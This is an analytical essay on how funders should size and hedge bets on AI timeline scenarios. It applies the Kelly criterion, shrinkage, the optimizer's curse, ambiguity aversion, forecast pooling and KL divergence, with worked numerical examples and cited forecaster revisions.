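Averaging probability estimates makes sense when people interpret the same evidence differently, but not when they have different evidence. The LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the example of two people who suspect Bob of a murder, one at 40% because of a bloody sock and the other at 20% because of an overheard conversation. If both started at 10% and the two clues are independent, together they make Bob's guilt 60% likely, which is higher than either estimate. AI forecasters mostly look at the same trends, so averaging suits their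 estimates better.

In *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, Browne and Whitt show how a gambler with logarithmic utility should bet over many rounds when the probability of winning is unknown. The gambler stakes the Kelly fraction for the current average probability, without reducing it for uncertainty, and updates the average after each round. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the average is 60% and the first stake on heads at even money is 20% of the bankroll. After a head, the average rises to 61.7% and the next stake is 23%. After a tail, it falls to 57.5% and the next stake is 15%.

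All this assumes that the probability used in the formula is an average of everything the bettor has reason to believe, but often it isn't.

### The optimizer's curse

When someone picks an option because its estimate is the highest, that estimate will be too high on average, even if the estimates were unbiased before the choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options, each truly worth zero. If an analyst estimates each one with no bias and a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options, it averages about 2.

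The exaggeration shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. If the true values of the three options are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, up from 0.22 before the correction.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a July post on a statistics blog, stresses that picking the option with the highest estimated value can be the right choice even though the estimate is too high. But a Kelly bettor also has to decide how much to stake, and the stake grows with the estimated edge. Suppose a bettor studies thirty fair coins and estimates each one's chance of heads with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The coin with the highest estimate will seem to land heads about 60% of the time. At even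 money, the Kelly formula then gives a stake of 20% of the bankroll, and a bettor who follows it loses about 2% a round.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, makes the same distinction formally. Finding the best treatment and estimating how good it is are separate goals, and the best correction depends on the goal.

The curse can also lead to the wrong choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the number of coins plus noise from rolling two dice and subtracting one from the other. The first box has tiny dice and a label of 50. The other nine have 20-sided dice and labels ranging from 36 to 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins, including the one marked 60.

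Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves towards that expectation. In the box example, the nine labels average about 49, and the dice alone would produce nearly all the spread between them. The best guess for the box marked 60 is therefore only about 49 coins, so the box marked 50 is the better choice.

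titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains the problem for an organiser who estimates what each charitable intervention would achieve and picks the best. The worry is greatest when the interventions are very different. As a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points out, the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of cash transfers. The same may be true within AI safety. It is harder to estimate what a research community in China will achieve by 2045 than what governance work will achieve next year, so the best-looking grant for the long scenario is probably more exaggerated than the best-looking one for the short scenario.

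### What a wrong probability costs in repeated bets

Suppose a bettor thinks a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the truth is 52%. At even money, the bettor's full Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll, when it should be 4%. The growth rate is 0.52·ln(1.2) + 0.48·ln(0.8) ≈ −0.012, so the bettor loses about 1.2% a round even though the bet is favourable. At half Kelly, a 10% stake, the loss is 0.1% a round. After 100 typical rounds, a $100 bankroll shrinks to $29 at full Kelly and $90 at half Kelly.

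Half Kelly gives up 0.5 percentage points of growth per round if the bettor's 60% estimate is right and saves 1.1 points if the estimate is 8 points too high, which seems like a good trade.

But the estimate could also be 8 points too low. If the coin lands heads 68% of the time, half Kelly gives up 2.1 points per round. A bettor who thinks 52% and 68% are equally likely does best by staking the full 20%, because the average is 60%. Half Kelly is better only if the bettor has more reason to worry that the estimate is too high than too low.

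Gamblers usually have more reason to fear overestimating their chances. They bet when their own estimate is higher than the bookmaker's, so they disproportionately make bets where they were too optimistic. Chu, Wu and Swartz derive smaller stakes in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster* because, they say, sports bettors often overestimate their chance of winning.

### Baker and McHale's shrinkage

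Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, went further and argued that a bettor with an uncertain estimate should always bet less than full Kelly. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, a set of notes on his website, works through their argument. It goes as follows:

1. Fix the true chance of winning. Say a coin lands heads 70% of the time and pays even money, so the right stake is 40%.
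2. The bettor doesn't know this and has only an estimate, which is right on average but scatters around 70% with a standard deviation σ.
3. The bettor works out the Kelly stake for the estimate and multiplies it by a shrinkage factor k.
4. For each possible estimate, calculate how fast the bankroll would grow given the true 70%. Average over all the estimates and choose the k that gives the highest average.

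Morse did the last step numerically and found that the best k is close to 1 when σ is 5 percentage points and about one half when σ is 20 points.

The reason is easiest to see with an approximation. Near its peak, the growth curve is almost a parabola, so the growth lost is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between the actual stake and the right one. If f is the right stake and s is the standard deviation of the estimated stake, the average squared distance is

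(1 − k)²·f² + k²·s²

The first term is the cost of betting too little on average, and the second is the cost of the scatter. The total is lowest when

k = f²/(f² + s²)

At even money, s is twice σ, so with the 70% coin, k is 94% when σ is 5 percentage points, 80% when it is 10 and 50% when it is 20. *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the same rule of thumb in terms of the edge divided by its standard deviation.

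Lowering k slightly from 1 adds almost nothing to the first term and cuts the second by more, so some shrinkage always helps. Baker and McHale proved this without assuming a particular distribution for the estimates, provided the bettor can back either side of the bet. They also found that shrunken stakes did better than raw Kelly in a simulation and on tennis betting data.

The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. The formula for k uses the true edge, which the bettor doesn't know. Using the estimated edge instead shrinks the bet too little, because noise tends to make an edge look larger than it is. Chu and his co-authors also found that their stakes depended markedly on how they scored the bettor's mistakes.

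### Shrink once

Doubt about the probabilities never shrinks the bet in Browne and Whitt's model and always shrinks it in Baker and McHale's. Commenters on *Never Go Full Kelly* attribute the difference to what each calculation averages over. Baker and McHale hold the true probability fixed and average over the estimates a bettor might have made, while Browne and Whitt hold the gambler's observations fixed and average over what the true probability might be. One commenter argued that only Browne and Whitt's approach makes sense for a bettor, who can see the estimate but never the true probability. Morse was similarly uneasy about Baker and McHale's method, which seemed to him neither fully Bayesian nor fully frequentist.

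The two approaches agree once the bettor uses a sensible prior. Suppose the bettor sees many coins whose true chances of heads scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimates scatter around the true chances with the same standard deviation. Coins with an estimate of 60% then land heads about 55% of the time. A full Kelly bettor who knows this stakes 10%, half the stake for the raw 60%. Baker and McHale's formula also gives one half if f² is replaced by its average over all the coins.

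Shrinkage turns a raw estimate into a proper average, and applying it twice is a mistake. A bettor who had already lowered their estimate from 60% to 55% and then halved the stake again would lose about a quarter of the available growth.

The obvious probability for a gambler to shrink towards is the bookmaker's. Morse shows that staking a fraction k of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount for a weighted average of the bettor's probability and the bookmaker's, with weight k on the bettor's. Before the 2020 US presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60% chance and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90%. A bettor who fully believed FiveThirtyEight should have staked 75% of the bankroll. One who trusted the two equally should have put Biden's chance at 75% and staked half as much, 37.5% of the bankroll.

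Whether the funder should shrink the 25% therefore depends on where it came from. If the funder reached it by weighing Ord, the expert panel, the AI Futures Project and the record of experts underestimating progress, they should use it as it is. If they took it from one model, or from the most persuasive article they read that month, it is a raw estimate and they should shrink it.

### Why a nearly risk-neutral bet is fragile

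A shift of a few percentage points in the credences can move a risk-neutral funder's whole budget, but the effect shrinks as curvature rises. The table shows the share of the budget that goes to the short scenario at different credences in it, using the earlier stakes weights of 2, 1 and 1. The remaining probability stays split 60/40 between the medium and long scenarios.

| Curvature (η) | Credence 20% | Credence 25% | Credence 30% |
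|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 46% | 59% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% | 40% |

The risk-neutral funder switches to the medium scenario below about 23%, and nobody can tell 23% from 25%.

A risk-neutral funder whose credence is slightly on the wrong side of this line loses little expected good, because the two scenarios are nearly tied there. The loss is much larger when the credence is badly wrong. If the right credence is 10%, money spent on the short scenario does 63% less good than it would have in the medium one. For a logarithmic funder who splits the budget 40/36/24, the same mistake is like losing about 10% of the budget.

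The optimizer's curse also affects this funder most, because it puts everything on the scenario with the highest estimated product of credence and stakes weight, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high. If all three scenarios were equally good and the funder's estimate of each had a standard error of 30%, the top one would look about 25% better than it was, on average. A logarithmic funder makes the same estimation errors, but each error moves only part of the money.

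If a risk-neutral funder's true average is 25%, the whole budget still belongs on the short scenario. But this funder needs to work much harder than the logarithmic one to be sure of that average. Changing direction also hurts grantees, so it makes sense to require a clear change in the evidence before moving the budget.

### Refusing to average

Some people reject averaging altogether. If the evidence fits anything from 10% to 60%, they see no reason to act as though the answer were exactly 35%. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour pays, although they have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second.

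One rule for such people is to judge each option by its expected result under the least favourable probability in the range. Suppose a risk-neutral funder with equal stakes weights is dividing money between the short scenario and all later dates. If the funder averages the probabilities, all the money goes to the later dates, where each dollar has a 65% chance of being useful. Under the worst-case rule, that chance is only 40%, so the funder splits the money evenly and is sure that half of it will be useful. Buchak argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to divide money between charities in this way, separately from aversion to risk.

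Ambiguity aversion can increase the bet on short timelines. A logarithmic funder who averages the models gives the short scenario 35%. If equal funding would leave the two scenarios equally good, the worst-case rule raises this to 50%, because a small share does very badly if the 60% model is right. The worst-case share also depends on how the funder divides the scenarios. Splitting the later dates 60/40 into medium and long lowers it to 34%, while the averaging funder's share stays at 35%.

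The main drawback of the worst-case rule is that it can reject grants one at a time even when funding them together would be a sure success. Suppose two grants cost $1 million each. One does $2.2 million worth of good if the short scenario is real and nothing otherwise, and the other does the same if it isn't. Buying both gives $2.2 million of good for $2 million in either scenario. Judged alone, the first grant has a worst-case value of $220,000 and the second $880,000, so a risk-neutral funder who follows the rule rejects both. An averaging funder values the second at $1.43 million and buys it. A funder can avoid the problem by judging the whole portfolio at once, but applications arrive one by one, and much of the portfolio belongs to other funders.

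Another approach is to rule out an option only if some alternative does better under every probability in the range. In the example, this lets the logarithmic funder give the short scenario any share between 10% and 60%. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this rule is plausible for deep uncertainty but is in tension with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed. The rule is of very little help to a funder who must set a budget this year.

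Averaging the probabilities seems a better policy than ambiguity aversion. The discomfort that makes ambiguity aversion attractive is often a sign that the average is a poor estimate, which the funder can improve.

### When the same mistake affects every year

Grants aimed at the same date succeed or fail together, and so do grants made in different years if they all rely on one view of AI timelines. Suppose a funder gives $20 million a year for five years, based on a single view that has a 70% chance of being right. The chance of getting all five years wrong is 30%. If each year's plan instead had an independent 70% chance of being right, that chance would be 0.2%. The expected amount of well-aimed money is $70 million in both cases.

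How a lasting error in the probability should change a bet depends on the bettor's curvature. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 52% or 68%, and a bettor stakes 20% on heads every round. If the chance is redrawn each round, $100 typically becomes about $750 after 100 rounds. If it is drawn once and stays fixed, $100 typically becomes either $29 or about $19,200, depending on the draw. The average logarithm of final wealth is the same in both cases, so a logarithmic bettor who can't learn the coin's chance during the game is indifferent between them. A bettor with a curvature above 1 should stake less when the error lasts, and one with a curvature below 1 should stake more.

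The same thing happens with stocks. Suppose an investor isn't sure of the true premium μ − r, has a standard error of s, and keeps the same share in stocks for T years without revising it. Merton's share becomes

f = (μ − r)/(η·σ² + (η − 1)·s²·T)

where σ is again the volatility of stocks. At η = 1 the doubt drops out completely. At η = 2, with a 5-point premium, 20% volatility and a standard error of 2 points, the share over 30 years falls from 62.5% to 54%.

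Unlike a gambler, the funder with the 10% and 60% models can't learn from a long run of results. If the end of 2027 passes and AI research is still not fully automated, the funder's trust in the 10% model should rise only from 50% to 69%, and by then the funder can't move the money already spent on the short scenario.

Earlier evidence is more useful, so the funder could ask what each model predicts for the next six months. Suppose the 60% model gives a measurable milestone an 80% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, and the 10% model gives it a 20% chance. If the milestone arrives, the funder should trust the first model four times as much as the second, and the average credence rises from 35% to about 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the average falls to about 20%. Money that can wait until then without losing much of its value should wait, while governance work that has to start now should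 get the share that a 35% credence implies.

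## What a shrunken timeline bet should move towards

Suppose a funder adopts a 60% credence in short AI timelines from the most persuasive article of the month, then accepts that this raw estimate needs shrinking. A gambler with an equally shaky estimate would bet less and keep the rest in cash, which holds its value whichever horse wins. A timeline funder has no equivalent of cash, so the money taken out of the bet has to go somewhere else.

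### Unspent money is a bet on later dates

A dollar the funder still holds when AI research becomes fully automated can do very little, because grantees have no time left to hire anyone. Until the end of 2027, money in the bank therefore pays out like a grant that fails in the short scenario and works in the other two.

A logarithmic funder with $100 million, equal stakes weights, and credences of 25% in the short scenario and 45% and 30% in the other two should split the money 25/45/30. If the funder halves every bet out of caution, the bets are $12.5 million, $22.5 million and $15 million, and the other $50 million is banked. In the short scenario, the banked money achieves nothing. Otherwise, the funder spends it from 2028, split 60/40 between the other two scenarios, which brings their totals to $52.5 million and $35 million. Halving only the short bet would give the same totals. By the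 funder's own credences, halving every bet is as bad as losing 6% of the budget.

A $100 million endowment that earns 5% a year after inflation and gives away 5% is a more extreme case. It spends $5 million during 2027. Even if all of that went to short-timeline work, that amount would suit a logarithmic funder only if the chance of the short scenario were about 5%.

If MacAskill is right that money will do far more good during the intelligence explosion, holding it is instead a bet on the short scenario, and on the funder being able to spend it well in a hurry. Cash would be neutral only if a dollar did as much good before the explosion as during it, which nobody argues.

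Splitting a budget equally among three timeline scenarios is not neutral, because the split depends on how the funder defines the scenarios. A gambler who shrinks a bet can keep the rest in cash. The closest equivalent for a funder is a grant that is useful whenever advanced AI arrives, but such grants are usually less effective than those aimed at a particular timeline. So a funder who shrinks a timeline estimate has to move it towards some other view of when advanced AI will arrive.

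### Pooling several forecasters

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends a broad distribution, because he thinks a narrow one makes sense only for someone who believes their peers' judgment is hardly ever better than their own. He considers a mixture of three experts' views a reasonable option: those of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In 2023 they each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their forecasts had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal.

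Mixing forecasts means averaging the probabilities for each scenario. In a made-up example, an early forecaster says 60/30/10, a middle one says 25/45/30 and a late one says 10/40/50. Weighting them equally gives about 32/38/30.

The pooled forecasts must be about the same event and make the same assumptions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August assume no deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives the short scenario a 60% chance on that assumption, and the funder sees a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that pushes the date past 2027, the probability to pool is 42% (70% of 60%).

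Forecasters who share a model and talk every day shouldn't count as independent. A funder who gave each member of the AI Futures Project full weight would mostly be adopting the group's view.

### The cost of a wrong split

Write p(s) for the true probability of scenario s and a(s) for its share of the budget. With logarithmic value and equal stakes weights, the expected good depends on Σ p(s)·ln a(s), which is highest when a(s) = p(s). The shortfall from any other split is the difference between the two sums:

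D = Σ p(s)·ln p(s) − Σ p(s)·ln a(s) = Σ p(s)·ln(p(s)/a(s))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

To express D as money, imagine a funder who splits the budget perfectly but has lost a share x of it. Every scenario gets 1 − x times as much, so the expected logarithm falls by −ln(1 − x). Setting this equal to D gives

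x = 1 − e^(−D)

Suppose the true probabilities are 25/45/30 and the funder allocates 60/30/10. The three terms are 0.25·ln(0.25/0.60) = −0.219, 0.45·ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.182 and 0.30·ln(0.30/0.10) = 0.330. They add up to D = 0.293, so the mistake is like losing about 25% of the budget. Allocating 40/35/25 gives a D of 0.050, which is like losing about 5%.

The cost grows roughly with the square of the error, so partial corrections are worth a lot. Moving halfway from 60/30/10 to the true probabilities cuts the loss from 25% to 7%. Giving a scenario too little also tends to cost more than giving it too much. If the chance of the short scenario is 25% and it gets 5% of the money, the loss is 20%, whereas giving 25% of the money to a scenario with a 5% chance loses 13%. (In both cases the rest of the money is in the right proportions.)

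Shrinking towards a pool can mean betting more on the short scenario. Suppose a funder puts 10% on short timelines, 50% on medium and 40% on long, while the pool puts 25%, 45% and 30% on them. Halving the short bet and banking the money cuts that bet to 5% of the budget, while moving halfway to the pool raises it to 17.5%. If the pool is right, the original split loses 9%, the banked version loses 20% and the halfway split loses 2%.

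### A guarantee for the pool

The funder can't know whether the pooled forecast is right, but pooling limits how much worse they can do than if they had followed the best forecast in it. Betting on an equal mix of three forecasts never does worse than betting on the best of them with a third of the budget.

Write q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) for the shares that the three forecasts imply. The pool gives each scenario

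m(s) = (q₁(s) + q₂(s) + q₃(s))/3

No share is negative, so the pool's share m(s) is at least a third of each forecaster's share in every scenario. Whichever forecaster turns out to have had the best split, the pool spends at least as much on the real scenario as that forecaster would have spent with a third of the money. As long as extra money does no harm, the pool also does at least as much good as that forecaster would have done with that third.

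The proof doesn't use logarithms, so it holds at any curvature. It also doesn't require any forecaster to be right or the weights to be equal. If a forecaster has a weight of 20%, the pool does at least as well as that forecaster would have done with 20% of the budget.

A third of the budget is a weak guarantee, but the pool usually does much better. It falls close to that minimum only when the best forecaster was nearly certain of the scenario that occurred and the other two gave it almost no probability. The table shows the losses for the three made-up forecasters under logarithmic value.

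| Split the funder follows | Loss if the early forecaster is right | Loss if the middle one is right | Loss if the late one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (60/30/10) | 0% | 25% | 52% |
| Middle (25/45/30) | 25% | 0% | 11% |
| Late (10/40/50) | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Equal mix (32/38/30) | 18% | 1% | 15% |

The middle forecaster's split is nearly as safe as the pool's, but a funder has to know beforehand which forecaster is in the middle, and the middle forecast has changed a lot.

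The same guarantee becomes very strong in repeated betting. A gambler who gives each of three advisers a third of the bankroll will always have at least a third of what the best adviser would have made with all of it. Over 100 rounds, splitting the money this way lowers growth by at most 1.1 percentage points per round, and that limit falls further with more rounds. A timeline funder has only one round, so they can't spread any loss across rounds.

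Pooling forecasts doesn't correct errors that all the forecasters share. In Todd's tally, superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated recent AI progress even more than the AI experts did. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. A pool of academics and superforecasters would have consistently underestimated progress, which is a reason to include someone from the AI companies despite their financial interest. But a good record of forecasting next year's capabilities may not carry over to forecasting when AI will automate research.

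### How far forecasts have moved since 2025

Relying on one forecaster at one moment is risky, as the record of revisions shows. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

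| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both medians moved later by about three or four years during 2025, then moved earlier in 2026. The November update was a much bigger change, from Kokotajlo's earlier 28% by January 2029 to the group's 35–65% before 2028. The assumption about slowdowns may explain some of that change, but surely not most of it.

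Other forecasters revised their timelines at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts, including the community forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public. Most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The forecasters define AGI differently, and FutureSearch concedes that its common definition fits some of the forecasts on its chart only loosely.

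Within five years, Metaculus forecasters had earlier cut their estimate of the time until AGI from about 50 years to about five. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, a median of about seven years away.

These revisions are a stronger argument against planning around a median than against the forecasters. Kokotajlo's wide 80% interval from early 2026 covers every median in his column. A recent miss by the group's model is harder to excuse. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain,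 and Naam's data on real work point to slower progress.

FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly. In 2025, a funder following that reasoning would have moved towards later dates, just before the forecasts reversed direction.

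How much a changed forecast hurts a funder depends on how much money is already spent. A funder who put 20% of the budget into the short scenario when it seemed 20% likely, and now thinks it is 50% likely, has a split about as bad as losing 20% of the budget. A forecast that predates important evidence should also be updated before it is pooled with others, because averaging a February forecast with a November one treats a difference in evidence as a difference in judgment.

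### Short-timeline work now, long-timeline work later?

People commonly argue for doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is time, because delaying the long-timeline work does little harm. It is also easier to change plans when AI arrives after the forecast date than when it arrives before.

This is a better argument for researchers than for funders. A researcher can't save working hours from 2027 for 2035, so spending them on short-timeline work takes little from the future. A funder can save money, so every dollar spent on the short scenario now leaves a dollar less for the others, unless new money comes in later. Funders may be able to use the argument to decide which grants to make first, but it doesn't justify giving the short scenario more than its share.

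Waiting also does not protect the rest of the budget against short timelines. Suppose the funder holds back the $75 million meant for the medium and long scenarios until January 2028. If the short scenario is real, that money achieves almost nothing, just as if the funder had spent it on student outreach in 2026. Waiting helps only if the funder can learn something useful in the meantime. Strong evidence in early 2027 might still leave time to move money to short-timeline work. By 2028, researchers may also know much more about which technical problems matter, which is a good reason to delay some research grants.

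However, some work needs a long lead time. A funder who starts in January 2028 has eight years before the medium scenario ends and 18 before the long one does. A five-year project such as Ord's book fits into both, but student outreach that takes ten years would miss the end of the medium scenario in 2035. A research community in China that takes 15 years to mature would be ready three years before the long scenario ends, so further delay would be risky.

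Work that grows by recruiting people also loses more from a late start than the missed time alone. If a field doubles in size every three years, starting one year late leaves it about 21% smaller at any later date. Ord's example is AI governance. He didn't recognise the term when he met Allan Dafoe, one of the field's founders, ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. This is because the best option is often several times better than the second best, while the risk of finishing too late may reduce its value by only 20–50%. Under the November forecasts, the reduction would be larger, so fewer slow projects would remain the best option.

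A funder who accepts the argument for research grants should still fund the slowest worthwhile projects first, alongside the short-timeline grants, and save the money they could spend better after learning more.

### When a hedge becomes a bet

Ord's advice to lean somewhat further towards short timelines than the probabilities justify, because the world is least prepared for early AI, amounts to a stakes weight above 1. If a logarithmic funder puts a share a of the budget on a scenario with credence p, the weight that would justify the share is

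v = [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

The table applies this to a 25% credence in the short scenario, with the rest of the budget split 60/40 between medium and long.

| Share for the short scenario | Stakes weight that justifies it | Loss if the right weight is 1 | Loss if the right weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 2 | 5% | 0% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 22% | 8% |
| 80% | 12 | 50% | 32% |

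A funder who isn't sure whether the weight is 1 or 2 can reasonably hedge at 40%, since hedging unnecessarily loses about as much value as failing to hedge when it was needed. To justify 60%, the funder has to believe that doubling short-timeline funding does 4.5 times as much good in the short scenario as doubling the other budgets does in theirs. Someone who thinks the weight is 2 but spends 60% is acting as though the chance of the short scenario were 43%. The hedge has then become a bet on an early date, and the funder should either justify that probability or cut the share.

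The credences should be the funder's best guess about the dates, with all the extra concern in the stakes weights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and now says 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously. A funder who puts a date like that in the pool and then adds a stakes weight for urgency may count the same concern twice without noticing.

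Zvi objects both to plans that assume AI won't be transformative in 2027 and to plans that fail if it isn't. That standard is sensible for a whole budget but too strict for a single grant, because much of the best work suits only one timeline.

Some hedges can also do harm in the other scenarios. Ord expects that when 2027 passes without the events of *AI 2027*, some people will write off its authors and the wider community, even though the authors presented the year as an illustration. Grants for campaigns that name a year carry this risk. If each dollar of short-timeline grants undid 10 cents' worth of work in each of the medium and long scenarios, it would really cost $1.20. A logarithmic funder with a 25% credence and equal stakes weights would then buy about $21 million of these grants instead of $25 million, and spend the other $4 million making up for the harm.
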